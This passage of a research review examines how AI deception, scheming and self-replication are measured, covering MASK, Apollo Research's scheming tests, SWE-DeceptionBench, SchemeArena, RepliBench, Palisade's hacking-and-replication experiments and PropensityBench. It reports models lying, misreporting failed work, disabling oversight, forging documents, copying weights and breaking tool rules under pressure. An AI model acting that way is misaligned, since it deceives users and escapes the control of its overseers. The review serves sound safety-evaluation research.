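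Much of Llama's success also came from paraphrasing alone. When Pfründer and colleagues asked it only to paraphrase, without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the lies passed as true. That is about two-thirds of the 53.8% that passed on the first attempt when they asked it to fool the classifier. A model can therefore be good at making lies more convincing without much understanding of how an audience recognizes them, which weakens the claim that theory of mind drives deceptive skill.

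The study is limited because it tested one open-weight model against one classifier, and a human reader might notice different things. The researchers also dropped the 70 human rewrites that matched the original stories least closely, but none of Llama's, because only the human rewrites had strayed from the originals.

### How often models deceive: the MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model believes and the model intends someone to accept it. They infer belief by asking about a fact several times in neutral terms and treating a consistent answer as what the model believes. Then they ask for something like a press statement in a situation where the truth is inconvenient. If the statement contradicts the neutral answers, they count it as a lie. They build intent into each scenario instead of measuring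 it, so they avoided silly or openly fictional prompts.

The benchmark has 1,500 examples. Among the ten models with published lie rates, Grok 2 lied most often (63.0%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often (26.6%). GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases and GPT-4.5, a later and larger model, in 43.5%. People who checked a sample of 150 results by hand agreed with the automated scoring 86.4% of the time.

This study comes closest to comparing deception with general capability. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more factually accurate (Spearman correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). If the models were independent, the 95% interval around the honesty correlation would run from about −0.80 to −0.28, but the real uncertainty is greater because they come from only five families.

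Part of that correlation may come from the scoring, because MASK doesn't count a response as a lie if the model has no consistent belief for it to contradict. For example, a weak model that has beliefs about half of the facts and lies about 60% of those would have a lie rate of 30%. A stronger model that has beliefs about 90% of the facts and lies about 45% of those would have a lie rate of 40.5%. The stronger model would look less honest, even though it lies less often about the facts it has beliefs about.

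Training and prompting can change the tendency to deceive a lot. Ren and colleagues attribute differences in honesty more to design decisions and fine-tuning than to capability. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B raised its MASK honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%. The model had the same knowledge before and after, so a measure of that knowledge could not have predicted both scores.

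### Apollo Research's scheming tests

Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for scheming, has a model act as an agent with a goal, then lets it discover an obstacle, such as a plan to replace it. The model can comply or act covertly, for example by switching off oversight or copying what it believes are its own files. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares three prompts. One tells the model to pursue its goal above everything else, another only states the goal, and a third, used for a sandbagging task, gives no goal.

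More capable models schemed more often on average, with or without the strong wording, but results varied widely, and some schemed significantly less than their predecessors on particular tasks. More capable models also used more elaborate methods. An early version of Claude Opus 4 wrote a script to restore its preferred settings after its removal and forged a legal commitment with fake signatures, although a configuration error would probably have made the plan fail.

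Apollo Research originally treated the strongly worded version as a test of ability, assuming that a forceful enough instruction would override a model's own tendencies. It has since given up that interpretation. If one model schemes in 70% of runs and another in 30%, the first may be more able to scheme or just less reluctant. Only the version without a goal measures tendency cleanly.

Deception did not clearly keep rising with capability. In the one-line findings on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored lower than the older o1. An early version of Claude Opus 4 deceived more than any frontier model the organization had studied before May 2025. But GPT-5.4 had low rates of covert deception in March 2026, and in July 2026 Apollo Research found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was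 compared with. The summaries can't be used to calculate a correlation, because they give no rates and the tests changed over this period.

Newer models may also behave well because they recognize the tests. Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo Research had seen by May 2026. Apollo also reports that reinforcement learning in commercial training makes models more inclined to seek whatever they believe a grader rewards. The rate of visible deception could therefore fall because models are better aligned or because they are better at behaving the way graders want during tests.

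### Deception in software work

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven flagship models on realistic engineering requests. In "active" cases, the user asks for something impossible, such as proof that a program has no defects after three days of limited testing. The model deceives if it recognizes the problem but presents the goal as achievable. In "passive" cases, the user openly asks for help misleading others, such as by reporting a failed deployment as a success.

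| Model | Active, neutral request | Active, under pressure | Passive, neutral request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5% | 55.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 35.8% | 60.8% | 56.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 71.7% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 95.8% | 98.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.0% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.8% | 96.7% | 90.8% |

Incompetence explains very little of this. Hallucinations and failures to notice the problem, which the researchers counted separately, made up only 2% of the neutral active responses. That figure depends on the reasoning each model gave when asked, which may not match how it reached its answer.

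The models ranked similarly on the two kinds of deception, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86 on neutral requests. This is some evidence of a general tendency, although seven models is a very small sample. GPT-5.5 behaved differently under pressure, such as a warning about the consequences of failure. When asked neutrally for a zero-defect guarantee, it explained that testing could not provide one. Under pressure, it redefined "zero-defect launch" as a release with no known blocking defects and announced that the system qualified. That announcement would have misled a hurried manager even if every detail in it was accurate.

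Liu and colleagues didn't compare these rates with a general capability score. Capability probably wouldn't explain them well, since all seven models were flagships and their rates ranged from almost zero to almost 100%. A short reminder to be honest, with permission to refuse, cut active deception from 63% to 18% and passive deception from 79% to 40% in the four models that received it.

### The chimpanzee objection

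Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that much of the older evidence shows scheming. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare it with the evidence from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and observers took this as real language. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting him.

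Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, omitting control conditions, lacking a clear theory of what would count as evidence, and using language that assumes intentions. Their best example is GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker, which is much weaker evidence than it first appears. The researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the site for the model. The prompts aren't public, so readers can't check whether they hinted that the model should lie.

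They also object to leading prompts. If a prompt says that nothing matters except the goal, a model that disables an oversight tool may just be following instructions. They suggest imagining the same conflict in a harmless setting. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then informed that another is better, might waver between them, and nobody would call that dangerous. Role-play is a further problem, because an actor's performance as a gangster doesn't show how he behaves offstage.

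*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of leading prompts by switching extra goals, pressure and hints on and off. In each of its 400 scenarios, an agent could finish an ordinary task without scheming. With none of these additions, the agents schemed in 22–32% of runs. Pressure alone added 2–8 percentage points. Giving the agent a long-term goal, such as ensuring its own continued use, raised the rate to 74–81%. The prompt therefore accounts for most of the scheming, as Summerfield and colleagues suspected, but apparently not all of it.

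The remaining 22–32% is probably too high. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it, so the rates don't measure how common scheming is elsewhere. Their automated monitor is a bigger concern. On a sample that people had also labeled, its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, and it missed no case of scheming. Those three figures can all be true only if the monitor flagged every run in the sample, including the 17% that people judged not to contain scheming. Some of the scheming reported in the plain condition may therefore be false alarms.

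*Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes how easily such detectors go wrong. The researchers rebuilt Apollo-style scenarios and told models either that they were being evaluated or that they were in real use. According to one detector, o1 schemed far more when it thought it was unobserved. The transcripts showed that the detector had counted an empty file as a violation before the model had done anything. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives. After the researchers corrected the error, models behaved about the same in both conditions.

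The same team separated two motives that earlier scenarios had combined. In one condition, the model's own goal was safe but the company was about to deploy a harmful system alongside it. Six models responded in 79–100% of runs, so they usually noticed the problem, but they differed in how often they acted secretly. Claude Opus 4.6 objected openly in 88% of runs and acted secretly in 12%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly sabotaged the other system in secret. A detector that looks only for secret actions would have missed Claude's response in most runs.

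Better controls have therefore answered part of the objection. SWE-DeceptionBench found frequent deception with no reward or threat in the prompt, and found it in thousands of responses rather than a few striking transcripts. But the models it tested were still giving users what they asked for. Liu and colleagues suspect the deception comes from a habit of completing requests, which is a problem for anyone relying on the answers but is very different from a hidden plan. Apollo Research likewise described the covert behavior in its 2025 work with OpenAI as mostly reactive, and found no evidence of models pursuing misaligned goals over the long term. UK AISI now labels some misconduct in its own tests "cheating", and adds that the word doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

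### Whether ability and tendency move together

In the early comparisons, skill at deception and readiness to deceive both rose with capability. Later results show that the two do not always change together. Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4 before and after its final training. Without a forceful instruction in the prompt, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one. When instructed to pursue their goal above all else, the two versions did not differ significantly. The simplest explanation is that the final training reduced the model's readiness to scheme but left its ability mostly intact.

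For OpenAI's models, too, a high score for ability would have been a bad predictor of behavior. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored nearly perfectly on tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, above the human baselines. A month later, Apollo described GPT-5.4's rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage as low and comparable to those of GPT-5.3-Codex.

Tests of a model's ability to deceive also measure its tendency to deceive. In SchemeArena, detailed hints on how to scheme raised o1's scheming rate to 98%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only to 69%. Claude was presumably able to follow the hints but had less tendency to scheme. No published study appears to have measured both ability and tendency across a large set of models and reported how strongly they correlate.

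No published study appears to have tested whether theory of mind or reasoning predicts deception with general capability held fixed. The closest evidence comes from a few pairs of related models. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base network as DeepSeek-V3, and R1 lied less on MASK (42.9% against 53.5%). Extra training in reasoning evidently doesn't have to make a model more dishonest, although the two models' training also differed in other ways. In SchemeArena, Qwen3-8B and the four times larger Qwen3-32B schemed at nearly the same rate when they had a goal (81% and 79%).

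A proper test would need a large effect or many models. Suppose that a reasoning score correlates at 0.85 with training compute, and that compute correlates at 0.60 with lying, as on MASK. If reasoning had no link of its own to lying, it would still correlate with it at 0.85 × 0.60, or 0.51. With 27 models, the partial correlation would have to exceed about 0.39 to be statistically significant. The reasoning score would therefore need to correlate with lying at

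0.51 + 0.39 × √((1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.60²)) ≈ 0.67

Few component scores are likely to do that well. Researchers could avoid the problem by altering a single model. They could suppress the attention heads that Sahin and colleagues found, check that the model's other abilities were intact, and then run both a deception game and MASK. If the model's lies became easier to detect but no less frequent, theory of mind would matter for the ability to deceive but not for the tendency to do so.

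## Autonomous replication: splitting the behavior into tasks

Researchers who study autonomous replication mostly split the behavior into the tasks it requires, such as acquiring money or setting up a server. They test each task separately instead of scoring abilities such as reasoning or metacognition. These tests measure the dangerous behavior more directly than a travel-planning puzzle does, but when a model fails one, the testers still have to work out which ability it lacked.

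### The four domains of RepliBench

The most detailed set of these tests is the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from 2025. It covers four domains:

- **Obtaining resources:** getting the money or computing power to run new copies
- **Obtaining weights:** extracting the model's own weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, from a secured environment
- **Replicating onto compute:** installing a working copy on new machines
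- **Persistence:** keeping access to those machines and avoiding a return to human control

The researchers derived these domains by adapting fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts with a failure and works backward to the events it would require. They kept dividing each domain until they reached something they could test, which gave them 20 task families. The Institute's announcement lists 65 individual tasks in the text but 86 in a caption.

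Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven frontier models tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine of them in their hardest variants. A task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. This is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

The models were good at tasks with a well-defined interface, such as renting a suitable machine from a cloud provider. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they never passed the kind of identity check banks require, and they struggled to set up copies that kept running.

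### Why passing every part is not enough

The Institute concludes that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate on its own. A developer could use that as part of an argument that the model is safe. The Institute doesn't conclude that a model that can do all the tasks can replicate, because a model may do each one separately and still fail to replicate.

Suppose that replication takes five steps and a model completes each one 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all five in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of attempts. If it completes one of them only 20% of the time, the overall rate falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.2, or 13%, even though its average score across the steps is 76%. Raising the weakest step from 20% to 40% would double the overall rate, while perfecting the other four would raise it only to 20%.

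Real steps are unlikely to be independent, because a small mistake early on can ruin a later step. A model may also be able to retry failed steps. With three attempts at each step, the model in the example would complete the weak step 49% of the time and the others almost always, so its overall rate would be about 49% instead of 13%. It would have to notice each failure, which is one way metacognition could matter for replication. The failures would also have to do no lasting damage, such as alerting a security team.

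A model that fails a task on the list may also still be able to replicate. The list may not cover every route. For example, a model that breaks into somebody else's server doesn't need to pass an identity check to rent one. The model also may not have tried. In the RepliBench tests, some models claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue.

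### From under 5% to over 60%

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, follows 11 of the 20 task families over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The 60% those two models reached is an average across four domains, not the share of attempts in which they could replicate. The best models still did well mainly on the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and maintain access to them. A hypothetical model that scores 90% on two domains and 30% on the other two also averages 60%, but it would complete all four in only about 7% of attempts if success in each domain were independent. The tasks were also simplified versions of those on the real internet, and the Institute judged that models were unlikely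 to succeed in real conditions at the time.

### What counts as replication

Experiments that test replication more directly use very different definitions. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the loosest. Its easiest task requires an agent to copy its own program code within a folder, and its most advanced copying task requires the agent to copy the code to a neighboring container, an isolated software environment on the same network. No task requires copying a model's weights. Eight models attempted five tasks each and passed 26 of the 40 (65%).

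Those results don't match the models' general capability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lighter version of Google's model at the time, passed all five tasks, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 passed two each. This is weak evidence that replication is a separate ability, because each model apparently had only one attempt per task, and the combined score, which also rewards speed and stealth, seems to contain an error. Under the published formula, a model that passes only two of the five tasks can score at most about 51, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and has a score of 52.76.

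*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026), from the AI safety organization Palisade Research, used a much stricter definition. Palisade instructed ten models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a language model there. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%.

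The 81% is the rate at which Claude copied the weights of an open model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, not its own. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were tested this way because they run on their developers' servers, where the agents in this experiment couldn't reach the weights. Four Qwen models attempted to copy their own weights, and the best succeeded in 33% of attempts. To copy itself, a closed model would also have to get its weights out of its developer's systems and find much more powerful hardware to run them on.

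A copy that answers requests may not be able to make another copy. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts on the original target. When Air and colleagues started new attempts from successful copies, the rate was 9% on the next target and 6% on the one after that. If each copy had only one attempt, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries. But copies in the real world could try repeatedly. One smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed a chain of three across machines on three continents in under three hours, with no human intervention after the initial prompt.

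The conditions were easy, since each server had the hardware to run the model, one simple weakness and no other defenses, and the prompt told the agent where to find the server. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that outside experts were more worried about criminals using such agents than about models escaping on their own. However, the newest model tested, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

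### Where the attempts failed

Air and colleagues recorded how far each attempt got. The table shows the share of attempts that reached each stage, excluding attempts in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Took control of the server | Copied the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
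| GPT-5 | 96% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 81% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the researchers link the jump from 6% to 81% to better hacking and coding. Better hacking can't explain the jump, because Opus 4 already took control of the server every time. The improvement came in the steps after the break-in, which were moving very large files, installing software and getting it to run.

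Across the ten models, the rate of taking control has a Spearman correlation of 0.09 with the rate of producing a working copy. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. The Qwen models also worked in a different setup, where a second agent took over after the break-in. The low correlation depends on the targets being easy to break into. On well-defended servers, the break-in might become the step most likely to fail, and hacking skill would then predict replication much better.

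The weakest step also changed from one Claude model to the next. Opus 4 usually failed to copy the weights. Opus 4.5 usually copied them and got the software to start in 70% of attempts, but only 23% of those attempts produced a copy that answered, compared with 85% for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.5 had matched Opus 4.6 on that final step alone, its overall success rate would have risen from 16% to about 60%. A component can predict replication well only while it limits models, so a test of copying large files would have been a good predictor for Opus 4 but would have explained little of the difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

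### Ability under instruction and unprompted attempts

All these success rates come from models that the researchers told to replicate. GPT-5.4 refused in 56% of its attempts. It produced a working copy in 33% of the attempts where it cooperated, but in only 15% of all attempts. Refusals also varied by target, with Qwen3.5-122B refusing 62% of the time on one and never on another.

By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous replication attempts in its tests, but other researchers have seen them under particular conditions. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) put more than 20 agents in charge of realistic computing tasks and measured how often they copied themselves uncontrollably. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models attempted to replicate under operational pressure. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes experiments in which models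 moved another model's weights to a different server to save it from deletion. These results show that some models will copy weights without a direct order, but they don't show which models could do so against real security.

### METR's time horizon

Replication is a long task, so the length of task a model can complete is an obvious candidate for predicting it. METR measures this with the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR first times human experts on more than a hundred software tasks, then fits an S-shaped curve to a model's results. The curve is similar to the one Zhou and colleagues use, but it measures difficulty by the time a human needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

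GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. Models usually finish such tasks much faster than people. But GPT-5 didn't have an even chance on each task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a long enough horizon could therefore still consistently fail at a particular step of replication.

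METR (2026) estimated in its January 2026 revision of the measure that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. METR added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

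The growth rate is more certain than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

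Equal ratios between horizons also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A study that used horizons to predict replication would need to account for this.

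### Which general ability tracks replication

Three of Air and colleagues' models have time horizon estimates for comparison. The two Claude estimates come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | About 2.3 hours | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) | 81% |

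The models are in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in six. A general capability score would probably put them in that order too, so the comparison can't show that task length predicts anything beyond general capability. The time horizon also reflects skill in specific fields as well as task length. METR's tasks combine software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a model could get a longer horizon just by becoming a better programmer.

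Longer trends have the same problem. Between late 2023 and mid-2025, the success rate of the best models on the Institute's hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%. On apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, it rose from under 9% to 50%. Replication scores also increased over roughly the same years, so all three abilities appear to predict one another, but this could be only because newer models are better at all of them. The Institute has tested more than 30 frontier systems, but its report gives trends over time, not correlations between models with general capability held fixed.

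Models of the same size make a slightly better comparison. Qwen3.6-35B and Qwen3.5-35B have the same number of parameters, but the newer model took control of the server in 81% of attempts and the older one in 36%. The newer model also produced four working copies in 31 attempts, while the older one produced none in 25. Qwen3.6-27B did at least as well as the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, so size alone is a poor predictor of success. Air and colleagues did not test software skill separately, so their results can't show what changed.

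Of the three candidates, software skill fits the failures best, because most of the work after the break-in is ordinary system administration. The closed models hardly differed in cyber skill on these targets. Task length might also matter, because getting a copied model to run is much like debugging a complex system, which METR describes as a typical multi-hour task. In METR's description, each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

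METR's November update also gives a reason not to extend the trend to every part of replication. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on work that requires judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Developers can easily check whether a copied model answers requests, so they can train models on similar installation work. Checking whether a model can stay undetected for months is much harder, and that ability may improve more slowly.

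### Whether a cognitive component adds anything

No published study appears to have tested whether reasoning, planning or metacognition predicts replication better than a general capability score does. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores autonomy and cyber capability separately, but as parts of a composite risk score. Raizada and colleagues cite earlier work in which more capable models got further through the steps of replication, which is evidence that general capability predicts replication.

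Reasoning is linked to replication indirectly, through hacking. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found a strong correlation between general reasoning and success at hacking challenges. Reasoning would therefore help predict replication only where hacking is the obstacle, which it wasn't for the closed models in Air and colleagues' experiment.

The same risk analysis gives some evidence that planning and metacognition matter. The models it covers consistently failed challenges that required long-horizon planning. They also tended to succeed on their first try or not at all, because they couldn't debug their work or change strategy after an error. In the retry example above, a model that couldn't recover from errors would stay at 13%, while one that could would reach 49%. But these failures were on hacking challenges, and nobody has measured whether models that recover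 better also replicate more often.

Working memory is another candidate. Air and colleagues report that most failures after the second agent took over happened because a transfer timed out or an agent ran out of space in its context window. They don't count either as a limit on capability, but running out of space arguably is one, since a model that kept shorter notes or discarded old output might have finished. They gave the Qwen models a second agent partly to avoid this problem but did not compare success rates with and without the second agent.

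Researchers could run a harmless test in which a model installs ordinary software on an empty server that the testers own. This would cover much of the work on which the closed models differed, without any break-in or self-copying. Testers could give many models this task along with existing tests of error recovery and planning, then check whether either kind of test predicts success at the installation better than general capability alone. They could also introduce a fault partway through and record whether the model notices it, which would measure recovery directly instead of inferring it from a questionnaire or a puzzle.

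## Adding tendencies to capabilities in one predictive model

In Palisade Research's replication experiment, GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in a third of the attempts where it cooperated, but it refused more than half the time. Predicting what a model will do therefore requires estimating its willingness as well as its ability. Researchers have started to combine the two. One team uses a curve to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, and another multiplies scores for motive, capability and evasion to predict harmful behavior in simulations.

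### A curve for tendencies

More ability almost never makes a model do worse, but a tendency can cause failure by being too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of choosing between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These options pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best, but a model that is slightly too cautious takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500.

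They place each tendency on a scale that runs from about −3 to +3, with 0 as neutral. Every question has an ideal band, the range of levels at which a model is likely to succeed. For the gambling question, where higher numbers mean more caution, the band runs from −3 to 1. The chance of success is the product of two S-shaped curves, one that rises at the lower limit and one that falls at the upper limit:

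P = A × 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − lower))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−a(upper − θ)))

Here θ is the model's tendency, *a* is the steepness of the curves, and *A* is a scaling factor that makes P equal 1 in the middle of the band. The researchers also make the curves steeper for narrow bands, which keeps P close to 0.5 at both limits. If the basic steepness is 1, the gambling question has an *a* of 1.65 and an *A* of 1.08. A model at −1, the middle of the band, always succeeds. The chance of success is 0.90 for a neutral model, 0.54 for a model at 1 and 0.17 for a model at 2.

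If a question has no upper limit, the falling curve is always 1 and the formula becomes the two-parameter logistic curve for abilities, so the same formula can describe both abilities and tendencies. A task that requires misleading someone might have only a lower limit, because a model would fail it if its tendency to mislead were too weak, but not if it were too strong.

Two numbers describe the band because both its position and its width matter. Suppose a model has to choose the pot with more money. A slight preference for red is enough to make it choose a red pot holding $100 over a blue one holding $101, but it would take a strong preference if the blue pot held $200. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replaced each band with its midpoint, their predictions got worse in all six comparisons on their main test, by 0.009 to 0.017 in AUROC.

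### What mild tendencies add

The four tendencies they studied were mild: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. They used prompts to push twelve models to different levels of each tendency, then estimated the level from the models' answers to about 350 easy multiple-choice questions. For most models and tendencies, the correlation between the prompted and measured levels was at least 0.9. Without any prompt, the models differed a lot. For example, Llama 3.2 was strongly risk-seeking (−2.79), while Nemotron was almost neutral (−0.05).

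To test whether tendencies improve predictions, the researchers gave models 360 questions with accompanying texts. Half of the questions had no answer in the text, and the model was supposed to say so. A random forest then predicted which questions each model would get right, using ratings of each question on the 18 ADeLe scales, with or without the ideal bands.

| Prompted tendency to overreach | Ability ratings only | Plus the band for overreaching | Plus all four bands |
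|---|---|---|---|
| Low (−2) | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| Neutral (0) | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| High (+2) | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

The band for overreaching raised AUROC by a little under 0.02, and the other three bands made no consistent difference. The researchers repeated the comparison on six benchmarks not designed around a tendency, such as law school admission questions. When the forest was trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the bands added 0.0015, which could easily be chance. On a benchmark left out of training, they added 0.019, and AUROC rose for 10 of the 12 models. With that gain, the forest ranks about 19 more pairs correctly out of every 1,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

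This gain is real but small, and it doesn't show that a tendency score can identify a dangerous model. The forest received ratings of the questions, not the models' own measured tendencies. According to the abstract, combining abilities and tendencies predicts better than using either separately, but the results include no predictor that uses tendencies alone. The forest also predicted whether models answered correctly, which tendencies may affect much less than they affect behavior. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect tendencies to matter more when models work as agents, act over long periods or interact with people.

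### How pressure changes behavior

A tendency score is most useful if it stays fairly stable between situations. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with much more dangerous tendencies. Each of its 979 scenarios gives an agent a task and two simulated tools. The instructions forbid one tool and describe the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, so the agent has to break the rule or leave the task unfinished.

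The agent then receives up to twelve messages that put it under increasing pressure. There are six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's future, offers of more power, and signs that nobody is checking. The score is the share of runs in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at least once.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
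|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Models' behavior without pressure did not reliably predict their behavior under pressure. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked equally safe without pressure, but Gemini broke the rule six times as often under pressure. Across all 12 models, the rates with and without pressure had a Spearman correlation of 0.64. Rates also varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool in 90.5% of the scenarios about self-proliferation, which includes copying itself, and in 65.5% of those about biology.

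The increase probably overstates the effect of pressure, because a longer run gives the agent more chances to break the rule. The baseline covers one round of up to 12 turns, while a full run has 13 rounds. An agent with a 5% chance of breaking the rule in each round would break it in 49% of full runs (1 − 0.95¹³), even if the messages had no effect. Replacing the pressure messages with twelve neutral reminders would show how much of the increase comes from pressure.

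The comparison of tool names doesn't have this problem, since both versions are equally long. A harmless-sounding name made o4-mini almost four times as likely to use the forbidden tool, even with the same description and warning. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly, they identified the tool as forbidden in more than 99% of cases, so a test of whether models can identify what is forbidden could not have distinguished o3 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

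The researchers found a correlation of only about 0.10 between their propensity scores and ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). This is too little evidence to conclude, as they do, that general capability is largely separate from propensity. With 12 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, and users' votes are only a rough substitute for a general capability score.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) used more realistic tasks that did little to encourage misbehavior, and found that agents rarely broke rules to reach a goal. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful had a larger effect than raising the stakes or threatening the agent's existence. This fits the high rates of misbehavior in *PropensityBench*, where the forbidden tool is the only one that works. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says propensities remain hard to measure because realistic benchmarks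 are difficult to build.

### A low rate of harm can come from low ability

An agent may also do little harm because it never gets far enough to face the choice. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, separate this from refusal by splitting the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

rate of harm = share of runs that reach a choice × share of those choices that are harmful

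Suppose an agent acts harmfully in 10% of runs. It may face the choice in every run and refuse 90% of the time, or it may reach the choice in 20% of runs and choose the harmful action in half of those. In the second case, better skills could raise its rate of harm to 50% without any change in its tendency.

Qwen2.5-32B was tested in a simulated mailbox, where it had to read messages to discover that its goal conflicted with avoiding harm. Its rate of harm was low mostly because many runs ended with the model neither acting harmfully nor refusing. Refusals contributed much less. The more the model had to discover for itself, the less often it acted harmfully. A tester who saw only the rate could easily mistake this for good behavior.

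Jaipersaud and Creager also looked for a pattern in the model's choices. They had the model compare pairs of goals and pairs of harms, then used the comparisons to score each goal for importance and each harm for severity. When the model had to answer with a single letter, the sum of the two scores explained more than half of the variation in how it resolved conflicts it hadn't seen before. The tendency is regular enough to predict in this simple setting, but the result comes from one model.

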